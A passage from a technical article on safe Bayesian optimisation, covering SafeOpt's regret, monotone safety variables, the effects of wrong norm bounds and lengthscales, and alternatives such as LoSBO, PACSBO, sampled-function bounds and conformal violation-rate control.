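- The grid is too coarse, so the nearest uncertified neighbour is out of range.
- The seed is too close to the floor.

Even when some expansion is possible, the seed's margin affects how many trials it takes. Suppose h = 0, L = 10 and neighbouring settings are 0.05 apart, so that certifying a neighbour requires a lower bound of 0.5 at the seed. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, β = 6, and the readings average to the true value. A seed with f = 0.6 then needs about 36 trials to certify its neighbours. A seed with f = 0.52 needs about 900, and one with f below 0.5 will never certify them. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies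 these methods to mobile networks, warns that a search with a poor initial set and cautious exploration may never leave its starting region.

For the first 30 trials, the seeds with 0.52 and 0.6 look alike because the safe set stays the same size in both cases. They differ in how far the lower bound is from the required 0.5 and how fast it is rising. An engineer can record these figures, along with the number of expanders, and decide early whether to continue.

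A finer grid or a better seed may restart a stalled search. If the engineer knows of a safe setting on another hill, adding it to S₀ makes that hill reachable. Crossing the gap between hills requires extra protection, such as a backup controller that takes over during a bad trial.

### The cost of all the trials

The convergence theorem concerns only the final recommendation. In a clinical trial, each setting is a treatment that somebody receives, so the quality of the settings tried along the way matters too. The usual measure is *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall over T trials:

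R_T = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [f(x*) − f(x_t)]

where x* is the best safe setting. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per trial goes to zero.

SafeOpt can do badly on this measure because it tries expanders regardless of their objective values. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) consider this unavoidable in general. Unless more is known about the constraint, any part of the reachable set might lead to the best setting, so the search has to explore all of it.

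### Functions that rise with a safety variable

Losalka and Scarlett show that much stronger guarantees are possible if one parameter works like a dial from cautious to risky. Each setting is a pair (s, x). The *safety variable* s lies between 0 and 1 and could be the dose of a drug or the speed of a robot, while x contains everything else. A risk v(s, x), such as toxicity, must not exceed a limit c, so the constraint function is g = c − v. They assume that

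- v never decreases as s increases
- s = 0 is safe for every x
- v has a known norm bound and the noise is sub-Gaussian, as before.

Every safe setting is then reachable. From any safe pair, the search can reduce s to 0 without leaving the safe region, move to another x, and increase s again. The assumption about s = 0 is strong, since it amounts to having a seed for every x. It is natural for a dose of zero, but many controller gains have no comparable safe value.

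The goal in the earlier paper is to bring v as close to c as possible, as in a search for the highest tolerable dose. For each x, the algorithm M-SafeUCB finds the largest s at which the upper bound on v does not exceed c. Of these (x, s) pairs, it tries the one with the largest posterior standard deviation. It needs neither expanders nor a Lipschitz constant.

The regret proof is short. At a chosen pair whose upper bound equals c, the true risk is at most 2β_tσ_{t−1} below c, so this is also the most that the trial can lose. Adding up the losses gives

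R_T ≤ 2β_T √(4(T + 2)γ_T)

The algorithm also locates the entire safe boundary, with an error in v of at most 2β_T √(8γ_T/T). With β = 6 and γ = 10, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 1.2 million trials, which is still far too many for any experiment. This number does not depend on the size of the grid, but SafeOpt's bound does, and for the same values and 10,000 reachable settings it is about 620 million trials.

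M-SafeOpt, from the 2024 paper, handles an objective f that is separate from the risk and need not be monotone. It avoids increasing s where no safe increase could beat a setting already certified. This requires two more constants: L_f, the fastest rate at which f can rise with s, and m > 0, the slowest rate at which v rises with s. Suppose c = 1 and, at the highest certified s for some x, the lower bound on v is 0.8. With m = 2, v must reach the limit by the time s has risen another 0.1. If the upper bound on f there is 0.4 and L_f = 3, increasing s safely could raise f to 0.7 at most. If another certified setting has a lower bound on f of 0.75, there is no reason to increase s further for this x. M-SafeOpt discards x altogether if none of the settings already certified for it can beat 0.75 either.

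The regret is at most of the order

(1 + L_f/m) · (β_v √(Tγ_v) + β_f √(Tγ_f))

where the subscripts mark the values for v and f at trial T. The ratio L_f/m appears because uncertainty about v becomes uncertainty about the highest safe s, which in turn costs objective value.

Losalka and Scarlett argue that some conditions of this kind are necessary. Suppose v stays 0.001 below its limit from s = 0.4 to s = 0.9 and then crosses it. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, an engineer needs 10,000 readings at one setting to reduce the standard error to 0.001. If f rises by 1 per unit of s, a search that stays at 0.4 during those readings loses 0.5 in every trial. The delay grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

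For rough functions, a regret that grows more slowly than T may still be of little practical use. Vakili and colleagues proved in 2021 that γ_T for a Matérn kernel grows roughly as T^(d/(2ν+d)). For two parameters and smoothness 3/2, this is T^(2/5), and with Chowdhury and Gopalan's scaling factor the regret bound grows roughly as T^0.9. Halving the average shortfall in the bound then takes about 1,000 times as many trials. Without safety constraints, newer methods achieve regret of order √(Tγ_T), and halving the average shortfall in that bound takes about ten times as many trials. Some of these methods collect data in a few large batches, so a safe version could enlarge its safe set only after each batch, which may be too infrequent to find the boundary. Losalka and Scarlett leave open whether a safe method can match the better rate.

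### Experiments with monotone functions

Losalka and Scarlett tested M-SafeUCB on a simulated drug trial in which toxicity was 1/(1 + exp(−5 × dose × age)), with doses from 0 to 1, a rescaled age from 0 to 2, and a toxicity limit of 0.9. These settings make the highest permitted dose 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. In 100 trials, M-SafeUCB found this boundary almost exactly and tried no unsafe dose. SafeOpt and a purely exploratory rule were also safe and found the boundary about as well, but M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret. SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computation as M-SafeUCB. On a simulated pendulum, SafeOpt and M-SafeUCB had similar regret.

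In one test problem, a two-drug trial in which efficacy peaked at intermediate doses, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell towards zero, while SafeOpt-MC kept trying poor settings near the safe boundary. The two algorithms performed similarly in a pendulum task with a limit on angular speed. Losalka and Scarlett had built knowledge of the monotone risk into their version of SafeOpt-MC, so M-SafeOpt's advantage in the drug trial probably came from skipping unpromising regions.

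These results are evidence about typical behaviour and do not test the theorems. Most of the simulations had no noise, each ran only five times, and the algorithms used constant scaling factors and adjusted their kernels during the search. M-SafeOpt also received growth rates calculated from the true functions. When Losalka and Scarlett made these rates too cautious by factors of 2 and 5, regret fell more slowly. Rates that were too optimistic made regret fall faster on these smooth functions, but on other functions they could make the algorithm discard the best region. Optimistic rates cannot cause an unsafe trial, because M-SafeOpt certifies settings using only the upper bound on v.

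## What happens when the constants are wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee holds if the norm bound B, the Lipschitz constant L, the kernel with its lengthscale, and the noise level are all correct. The engineer has to set them before the first trial. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a poor first guess often does little harm because, as Stenger and colleagues describe, many users re-estimate the kernel's parameters as scores come in. A safe search has no such learning phase, because trials run to tune the constants would have to be safe, and the search cannot identify safe trials without the constants.

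The noise level is the easiest constant to measure safely, because the engineer can repeat the seed setting before the search begins. With ten repeats and normal noise, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation is 1.8 times the estimate. Repeating the seed setting also cannot show whether the noise is larger at other settings.

Measuring L would mean visiting the steepest part of the function, which may be where performance collapses. According to *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), Sui and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by estimating L for their random test functions from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same GP. The owner of a real machine has no such collection of similar functions.

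### One hundred functions of norm 10

Fiedler and colleagues used simulations, where a function's norm can be calculated, to test how much damage wrong constants do. They built 100 random functions on [0, 1] from the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14, and scaled each to a norm of exactly 10.

They first checked the bounds without running a search. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets, each with scores at 100 random settings and normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise variance to each data set, and checked whether the whole function stayed within β = 2 posterior standard deviations of the mean. On average, a function left the bounds in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum possible with that average, about 4,450, so the bounds must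 have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Optimization* (2020) also found that GP intervals can be too narrow. In its simulations, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the truth at most 82 per cent of the time.

A broken bound does not always cause an unsafe trial, since the error may be in the upper bound or at a setting far above the floor. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran the search itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They put each floor slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and gave the algorithm an L about 10 per cent above the true value. They compared β = 2 with *Real-β-SafeOpt*, their name for SafeOpt with the determinant form of β_t, which keeps the guarantee if B is valid. They set δ = 0.01 and tried a correct B, one too small and one too large.

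| Bounds | Runs that never left the start | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89 |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89 |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82 |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77 |

The final score is 0 at the floor and 100 at the function's maximum, averaged over runs.

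On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe with β = 2, as mentioned earlier, and 1,338 were unsafe with B = 2.5. A valid bound with δ = 0.01 would allow about 100. The worst function is a fair test because the guarantee has to hold for each function separately, and with 10,000 runs, chance can explain little of the excess.

An average over many functions can hide this failure. With B = 2.5, only 0.9 per cent of all runs contained an unsafe trial, which is within the permitted 1 per cent, so someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that B was large enough. But an engineer with a single machine might have the worst function, for which the rate is higher than the average.

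With the correct B, none of the million runs included an unsafe trial, although δ would have allowed about 10,000 unsafe runs. The valid bounds were much wider than these functions required, so nearly a third of the runs never moved beyond the starting point. In the same study, a variant that certifies settings using only L and a noise limit also had no violations, and almost all its runs moved beyond the starting point.

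A single exact observation shows how B controls the size of each step. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with variance 1, the floor is 0, and f equals 1 at a tried setting. Among all functions of norm at most B that pass through this value, the lowest possible value at another setting is

k − √(B² − 1) · √(1 − k²)

where k is the kernel value between the two settings. This stays above the floor up to a distance of 0.42 lengthscales for B = 2.5, 0.10 for B = 10 and 0.05 for B = 20. At 0.32 lengthscales, an engineer who assumes B = 2.5 concludes that f is at least 0.23. If the true norm is 10, f could be as low as −2.2 there.

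### A lengthscale four times too long

Fiedler and colleagues also ran Real-β-SafeOpt with the right norm but the wrong lengthscale. They drew functions of norm 10 from the RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, and gave the algorithm the same kernel with a lengthscale four times too long. Each run had 20 trials.

The published paper gives two contradictory figures for this test. It reports unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average over all functions cannot be higher than the rate for the worst one. If either figure is right, at least one function had a failure rate above 9 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent that δ allowed.

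A wrong lengthscale can invalidate the norm bound B because a function's norm depends on the kernel. For this Matérn kernel, making the lengthscale four times as long can multiply the norm by up to 8. A function with a norm of 10 under the correct kernel can therefore have a norm of 80 under the kernel the algorithm uses, so B = 10 is no longer valid.

With the squared exponential kernel, there may be no valid B. A single bump of that kernel lies outside the RKHS of every squared exponential kernel whose lengthscale is at least √2 times as long, so an engineer who overestimates the lengthscale by 42 per cent can rule out even very simple functions.

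When the lengthscale was a fifth of the correct one, performance suffered more, but Fiedler and colleagues mention no violations. A shorter lengthscale is usually more cautious, but it can make an existing norm bound B too small, because a slowly varying function must then be built from many narrow bumps, which can increase its norm. With a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, dividing the lengthscale by c can multiply the norm by up to c^(d/2), so an engineer tuning two gains who halves the lengthscale may also need to double B.

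The type of kernel seemed to matter less than the lengthscale. When Fiedler and colleagues ran the search on Matérn functions using a squared exponential kernel with the correct lengthscale, performance hardly changed. The safety theorem does not cover this case, because functions from a Matérn RKHS can be too rough to belong to the squared exponential RKHS.

### Why engineers cannot supply B

An engineer may know how steeply a score can change or what range it can take. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and, except in trivial cases, found no practical way to turn such knowledge into a numerical upper bound on the norm.

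Some of these formulas use the function's values at a finite number of settings, but they generally give only lower limits on the norm. For example, if f equals 1 at two settings whose kernel value is 0.9, its norm is at least 1.03. The true norm could still be 10 or 1,000, because the function may vary strongly elsewhere. Estimates from data can also be too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites earlier work in which the fitted function had a lower norm than the true one.

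Other formulas split the function into oscillations of different frequencies and give fast ones more weight. This explains what a large norm means, but the result depends on details that no engineer would know. With a squared exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength equals one lengthscale has more than 10,000 times the norm of a slow variation of the same height and extent. A ripple of height 0.001 would have more than ten times the norm of a slow variation of height 1. Such a ripple would make no difference to a drone, and noise of standard deviation 0.1 would hide it, but a valid B has to be large enough to cover it.

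Choosing a very large B as a precaution can stop the search altogether. Suppose the seed's true value is 1 above the floor, the prior variance is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If the readings average to the true value, the GP's lower bound at the seed rises above the floor after two trials if B = 10, six if B = 20 and about 420 if B = 200. Until then, the search cannot certify any new setting. In the experiments, just doubling the correct B kept two thirds of the runs at the start.

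The engineer also cannot tell whether a given norm bound is conservative. A bound of 200 may be far higher than necessary under one kernel and too low under another. Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical norm bound.

### Refitting the kernel during the run

For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, Stenger and colleagues recommend refitting the kernel's parameters during the search, with a mild prior to keep them within sensible ranges. In a safe search, this breaks the proof of the confidence bounds in two places:

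- The limit on the bias, Bσ(x), requires B to bound the function's norm under the kernel in use. Each refit changes the kernel and so changes the norm.
- The limit on the noise relies on a gambler who fixes the betting rule in advance. A kernel fitted to past scores depends on past noise, so the gambler's average wealth may no longer be a supermartingale.

Refitting can also make the model overconfident early in a safe search, when the trials are close together and almost any smooth function looks flat. Suppose the first two settings are one true lengthscale apart and both return a score of 1, with a squared exponential kernel of variance 1 and λ = 0.01. A lengthscale four times too long then has about three times the likelihood of the true one. The likelihood keeps rising as the lengthscale grows, so a maximum likelihood fit picks the longest value allowed. This narrows the intervals at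 untried settings, so the search certifies settings far from the only region it has sampled.

Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fixed the kernel before the quadrotor experiments and never refitted it. They also cite Adam Bull's 2011 result that maximum likelihood fitting during the search can give poor results even in Bayesian optimisation without safety constraints. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) lists combining hyperparameter tuning with bounds that hold at all trials as an open question.

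In 2019, Berkenkamp and colleagues published a method that shortens the lengthscale and raises B as the search proceeds, until the RKHS is rich enough to contain the function. This suits an ordinary search, which can recover from early mistakes, but a safe search needs valid bounds from the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that such a method might try unsafe settings.

### What successful hardware trials show

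Practitioners can reply that fixed, cautious constants have worked on real machines. For the linear quadrotor controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a lengthscale of 0.05 because they expected performance to change greatly when a gain changed by 0.05 to 0.1. To encourage caution, they also used 0.05 for the time constant and damping ratio of the nonlinear controller, although these parameters have a different scale. They set the prior standard deviation to 20 per cent of the initial tracking error, which was roughly the improvement they hoped for. These values turned out to be conservative for the real drone. They did not prevent the crash in the search without an angular velocity limit, because the tracking error did not indicate that a crash was coming.

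Stenger and colleagues report that many other hardware studies also fixed the kernel's parameters in advance, and that a Matérn kernel with short lengthscales is the most common choice. They also cite Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), who reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel parameters. They list that study among those with short lengthscales and fixed parameters, so these precautions are apparently not always enough.

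The successes show that real objectives and constraints are often regular enough for cautious settings to work. These functions may be easier to search than random functions of norm 10, which would explain why β = 2 has done better on hardware than in the simulations. Fiedler and colleagues accept the successes as evidence of cautious behaviour, but not of a hard safety guarantee.

There have been too few searches to show that the failure probability is low. If 30 comparable searches all finish without a violation, the true failure rate could be almost 10 per cent, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 searches in a row without a violation. Published searches are also a biased sample, since failed ones are less likely to be published and a team may have adjusted its constants in earlier runs on the same machine. Constants that suited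 one machine may also be wrong for another.

### Warning signs during a run

Data from a run can show that a constant is wrong, but cannot prove it right, because all the safe trials may lie where the function is smooth. An engineer can still check for the following signs after each trial, and should pause the search if one appears:

- Scores keep surprising the model. Before each trial, record the predicted mean and standard deviation σ. If the GP model is right, the score differs from the mean by more than 3√(σ² + λ) in only 0.27 per cent of trials. The chance of at least one such surprise in 30 trials is about 8 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 0.3 per cent.
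- Two scores differ by more than L·d(x, x′) + 2E, where E is the largest possible noise value. Either L or E is then too small.
- The data require too large a norm. The quantity yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of scores, can never exceed B² + (ε₁² + … + ε_t²)/λ. With 30 trials and normal noise of variance λ, the noise part stays below 51 with 99 per cent probability. For B = 2, a value above 55 is therefore strong evidence that B, the kernel or λ is wrong.
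- Repeated trials at one setting vary more than the assumed noise allows. The noise may be larger there than at the seed.
- A new confidence interval does not overlap with an earlier one for the same setting.
- A refit favours a shorter lengthscale than the one in use. The engineer can run this check separately, without using the refitted kernel to certify settings, and should ignore a refit that favours a longer one. For ordinary searches, *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (2014) proposes a similar correction, which lowers the upper limit on the lengthscale when the algorithm becomes overconfident.
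- The safe set has stopped growing and somebody suggests lowering B or β to get the search moving. Slow progress is not evidence that B is too large, and a smaller value needs a justification from outside the run.

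## Keeping the guarantee without a known norm bound

An engineer who cannot supply a norm bound B can instead supply a Lipschitz constant, a probability distribution over functions, or a tolerance for some violations. Each substitute gives a different guarantee.

### Certifying settings from the readings alone

Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It chooses trials as SafeOpt does but certifies settings without the GP. After a trial at x returns the score y, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

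y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible error in a reading. Suppose y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0. The true value at x is then at least 0.9, and the function falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.45 of x is safe.

The proof is as short as the example. Since y = f(x) + ε and ε ≤ E, f(x) is at least y − E. Therefore

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

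The seeds are safe by assumption, and every later setting passed this test, so every trial is safe.

The argument involves no probability, so if L and E are correct, no run on any function contains an unsafe trial. The noise need not average zero. A sensor that always reads slightly high causes no problem as long as its total error stays below E. Fiedler and colleagues note that E may vary with the setting and the trial number, and that any known limit on how much f can change over a given distance can replace L·d. MCLoSBO extends the method to several constraints, and its developers have tried it on a car.

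In LoSBO the GP only guides the search, so the engineer can change β_t during a run or refit the kernel after every trial. Either change would invalidate SafeOpt's proof. A lengthscale four times too long caused unsafe trials in SafeOpt even with the correct norm, but it cannot cause any in LoSBO.

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2 on the 100 functions of norm 10 on which they had tested SafeOpt. None of the million runs contained an unsafe trial. The average final score was 90.9, compared with 82 for SafeOpt with the correct B, and the share of runs that never left the start fell from 30 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The optimistic β that made SafeOpt unsafe probably helped LoSBO, where it encouraged exploration without affecting certification.

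### Where L comes from and what noise costs

The test gave LoSBO nearly ideal information. As in the SafeOpt runs, L came from the true function, which isn't available on a real system. The noise never exceeded 0.01, while functions of norm 10 can reach 10 in absolute value. Every seed also lay on the same hill as the function's maximum, so no search had to cross a valley to reach it.

For real systems, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say practitioners must judge each case. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. However, L at least has a meaning that engineers can discuss, such as the largest loss of performance per unit change in gain.

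However, L can be very large close to instability. For example, a system might start with a deviation of 1 from its target and multiply that deviation by a at every time step. After 100,000 time steps, the deviation is 0.00005 for a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 for a = 1.0001. A score based on the final deviation would have a Lipschitz constant above 100 million, and the steep part lies where the search must stop. A correct L for this score would make every step of the search tiny.

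LoSBO also makes poor use of repeated readings. It tests each reading separately, so only the highest reading at a repeated setting counts, and averaging has no effect on the bound. Normal noise has no strict limit, so any finite E makes the guarantee probabilistic. An engineer who plans 100 trials can set E to 3.3 standard deviations, and all 100 errors will stay below it with 95 per cent probability. If all 100 trials use one setting, the highest reading is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the lower bound is still about 0.8 standard deviations below the truth. The average of the same readings would typically be within 0.1 standard deviations of the truth.

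This would have mattered for the linear quadrotor controller, where the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the starting performance. With a floor 5 per cent below the starting score and 30 planned flights, E would be about 29 per cent. A flight with the starting gains would then certify a new setting only if noise raised its score by at least 24 per cent, which would happen about once in 140 flights. LoSBO therefore suits problems with precise measurements or seeds far above the floor.

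There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting. In SafeOpt, a narrow interval at x implies a lower bound high enough to certify the neighbours. In LoSBO, the GP interval at x can become narrow even though no reading there was high enough to certify them, and the search may then turn to other settings. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such failures exist but saw none in their experiments. They note that a user can adjust β_t if exploration is poor.

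### Estimating the norm during the search

Another approach keeps the norm bound but estimates it from the data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts with the norm of the posterior mean, which is usually too low, and corrects it with a neural network trained on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions whose norms are known. The network's inputs are the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the search has sampled the settings.

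Because the network's output has no guarantee, the program checks it against random functions. Each of these is a sum of kernel bumps that passes through the observed scores, up to noise, and has random weights elsewhere. The program calculates the norms of q such functions and requires

B ≥ (average norm) + (range of possible norms) · √(ln(2/δ)/2q)

The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of q independent draws can be from its expected value. In an example with 5,000 random functions and a true norm of 1, B had to exceed 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

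The guarantee assumes that the true norm is at most the expected norm of the random functions. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from drawing a finite number of functions, so it does not support this assumption. The theorem also concerns a single estimate of B, and Tokmak and colleagues left a safety proof for the whole search to later work.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* supplies that proof and replaces the average with a high percentile. At each trial, its algorithm does the following:

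1. It obtains a first estimate of the norm from a neural network.
2. It draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data and sorts them by norm.
3. It discards the functions with the largest norms. The number discarded depends on a permitted error γ and a confidence level 1 − κ. With γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, it is nearly 80.
4. It takes the largest remaining norm, or the network's estimate if that is higher, as B.

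The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − κ over the random functions, that every trial is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The values used in the experiments give 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, so up to about 11 per cent of runs may include an unsafe trial.

Instead of requiring a known bound B, the theorem assumes that, given the data, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The paper acknowledges that this puts a prior on f and makes the setting essentially Bayesian. The engineer sets that prior by choosing how many bumps to add and how large their weights can be. With 500 bumps and independent weights between −1 and 1, the typical norm before any data is √(500/3), or about 13. With weights between −0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.3. The choice of weights therefore plays much of the role of B, although the data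 can partly correct it.

In one test, the algorithm estimated the norms of 200 random test functions and underestimated two, well within the permitted 10 per cent. But the true norms were between 1 and 10, and the algorithm's own random functions started with norms of about 13, so the test shows little about how it would handle a function of norm 50.

In a PACSBO test with a true norm of 2, Tokmak and colleagues deliberately made the weights too small, using 100 bumps and a limit of 0.04, so the typical norm before any data was only 0.23. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not. The neural network was probably what kept PACSBO safe, since the assumption behind the guarantee was very doubtful here.

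Both methods also use *local norms*, which describe the function only near the settings tried so far. This can make B much smaller, since a function is often roughest in unsafe regions that the search never enters. The 2025 algorithm surrounds every tried setting with several cubes and estimates a norm in each. Its proof applies the guarantee to each cube separately. A search of 30 trials with three cubes each produces 90 estimates, and a guarantee for the whole search would have to allow for an error in any of them.

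Both methods tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, in which the controller must balance an upright rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. PACSBO had no failures in 15 trials, and the later algorithm had none in 30. In simulations, the later algorithm adjusted controllers for six standard control tasks after a change in conditions, such as added wind for a lunar lander. It improved all six controllers without a violation, whereas SafeOpt with a small assumed norm often crashed the lander.

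### Bounds from sampled functions

If a program can draw random functions that resemble f, it can also take the confidence bounds directly from them, without calculating a norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, does this as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a set of basis functions, such as cosines or kernel bumps, and a probability distribution for their weights. The engineer also specifies the distribution of the noise.
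2. The program draws random weights, which define a function, and a random noise value for each past reading.
3. It changes the weights as little as possible so that the function equals each reading minus its noise value.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times. At each setting, the lowest and highest values among the functions become l_t and u_t.
5. It certifies every setting where the lower bounds of all the constraints are above their limits.

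The required number of functions depends on the permitted error ν and the confidence 1 − κ. For a grid of 1,000 settings, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, a standard formula gives 21,338 functions. This formula allows for cases where a different function determines the bound at every setting. Usually a few functions determine all the bounds, so the program can draw fewer and count how many touch the upper or lower bound anywhere. In the paper's example, 674 functions were enough, and 28 of them determined the bounds. If f is one more draw from the same distribution, the chance that it falls outside the bounds somewhere is roughly 28 in 674, or 4 per cent. The margin between this and the permitted 10 per cent makes the 99.9 per cent confidence possible.

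Instead of relying on B, the method assumes that, given the data, f and the sampled functions are independent draws from the same distribution. This can fail even if the engineer picked the right distribution before the search, because step 3 does not in general produce the correct Bayesian posterior. Suppose f(x) has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and a reading at x is 2. The correct posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5, so there is an 8 per cent chance that f(x) is negative. The sampled functions have mean 2 and variance 1 at x, which puts that chance at only 2 per cent. The discrepancy almost disappears if the noise is small compared with the variation in f.

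With confidence 1 − κ, the setting chosen at a given trial is safe with probability at least 1 − ν. Like the sampled noise limits, this guarantee applies to each trial separately. Limiting the risk to 5 per cent over 20 trials would require ν = 0.0025 and very roughly forty times as many functions.

In return, the method can handle functions that no smooth kernel describes. In one simulation, the basis consisted of step functions with heavy-tailed weights, and the bounds contained a discontinuous test function after one reading and after fifteen. In another, the algorithm found the global maximum of a smooth function within 30 trials, none of them unsafe. On a real Furuta pendulum, it tuned two gains in 20 trials, with limits of 90 degrees on the arm's angle and 45 degrees on the rod's. No trial broke either limit, and the final controller let the rod swing much less than the initial one.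 The paper leaves the effect of a wrong sampling distribution to future work, although this is the main risk in practice.

### Promising a rate of violations

All the methods so far need some assumption about f. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, remove it by promising less. Their method limits the fraction of unsafe trials in a run of T trials to a chosen rate α:

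(number of unsafe trials)/T ≤ α

This holds in every run if the constraint readings are exact, whatever the constraint function is. If the readings are noisy, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the engineer knows a bound on the upper tail of the noise.

Guaranteeing an error rate is very different from guaranteeing no violations. In a search of 30 flights, α = 0.1 allows three crashes in every run, possibly including one on the first flight. SafeOpt with δ = 0.1 allows crashes in at most 10 per cent of runs. An error rate also does not limit how severe a violation can be.

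The method builds on *online conformal prediction*, which widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often they have recently been wrong. Zhang and colleagues keep a running total Δ_t, which rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial:

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(e_t − a)

Here e_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets how much Δ changes in response to each trial, and a is a target slightly different from α. The next β is the number for which a normal variable has probability Δ_{t+1} of falling within β standard deviations of its mean. If Δ_{t+1} reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the search can try only its seeds.

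This fallback is the basis of the proof. Once Δ_t reaches 1, no violation can happen until it has dropped below 1 again, so it can never exceed 1 + η(1 − a). Since Δ_t counts all violations so far minus a for each trial, a cap on Δ_t is also a cap on the number of violations. Setting

a = (Tα − 1 − 1/η + Δ₁/η)/(T − 1)

makes that cap equal to αT.

For example, let T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 1 and Δ₁ = 0, so that a = 0.081. The search starts with β = 0 and certifies every setting whose predicted constraint value is not negative. If the first trial is unsafe, the total rises to 0.92 and β to 1.75. A safe second trial lowers β to 1.40. If the third trial is unsafe, the total rises to 1.76, and the search must use its seeds for the next ten trials.

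The rule uses violations to identify danger, so the system must survive them and the seed must still work afterwards. It suits film recommendations or chemical reactions where a failure ruins only one batch. On a drone, the first violation may end the search. Choosing a tiny α also cannot guarantee zero violations, because β is finite at the first trial and that trial may be unsafe.

### Comparing a treatment with one the patient did not receive

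A clinical trial may require a new treatment to be not much worse than standard care for the same patient. Researchers cannot check this directly, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) combines the feedback rule with an estimate of the missing outcome.

They split earlier data from patients under standard care into two parts. One part trains a model that predicts the outcome under standard care, and the other shows how far such predictions tend to fall short. Adding a high percentile of these errors to a new prediction gives an upper limit U, which the true outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. If Y is the observed outcome of the new treatment and ω the permitted shortfall, the constraint function is

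q = Y − U + ω

Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 units, the percentile of the errors is 6, and ω = 2. The new treatment counts as safe only if it lowers blood pressure by at least 14 units. Returning to standard care always counts as safe.

Since U can be too low, some violations go unnoticed. Avery and colleagues allow for them by giving the feedback rule a stricter target:

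α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε)

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.04. If one constraint has four estimated outcomes, each with ε = 0.01, α′ falls to about 0.01, so the search has to return to standard care more often.

The feedback rule requires no assumption about the constraint function, but the estimate of U requires earlier patients who are comparable with the new ones. If the new patients are older, for example, the method gives more weight to older patients in the earlier data. The guarantee holds only if these weights are correct. The theorem gives a probability for each trial, but the proof supports only a limit on the average rate over a run, because the feedback rule controls only that average.

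Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on recorded film ratings. The rate of apparent violations stayed below α, and few of them were real. Bayesian optimisation without safety constraints had a rate far above α. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

### Treating the lengthscale as unknown

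A Bayesian guarantee doesn't require a norm bound, but the engineer still has to choose a kernel and its lengthscale. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, put a prior on hyperparameters such as the lengthscale and use the data to find a region that contains them with high probability. Their error bound holds for every hyperparameter value in that region.

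This is safer than refitting to a single best value. In the earlier example of two equal scores, a lengthscale four times too long had three times the likelihood of the true one. If both values had equal prior probability, the true one would still have a posterior probability of 25 per cent, so a 95 per cent region would have to include it.

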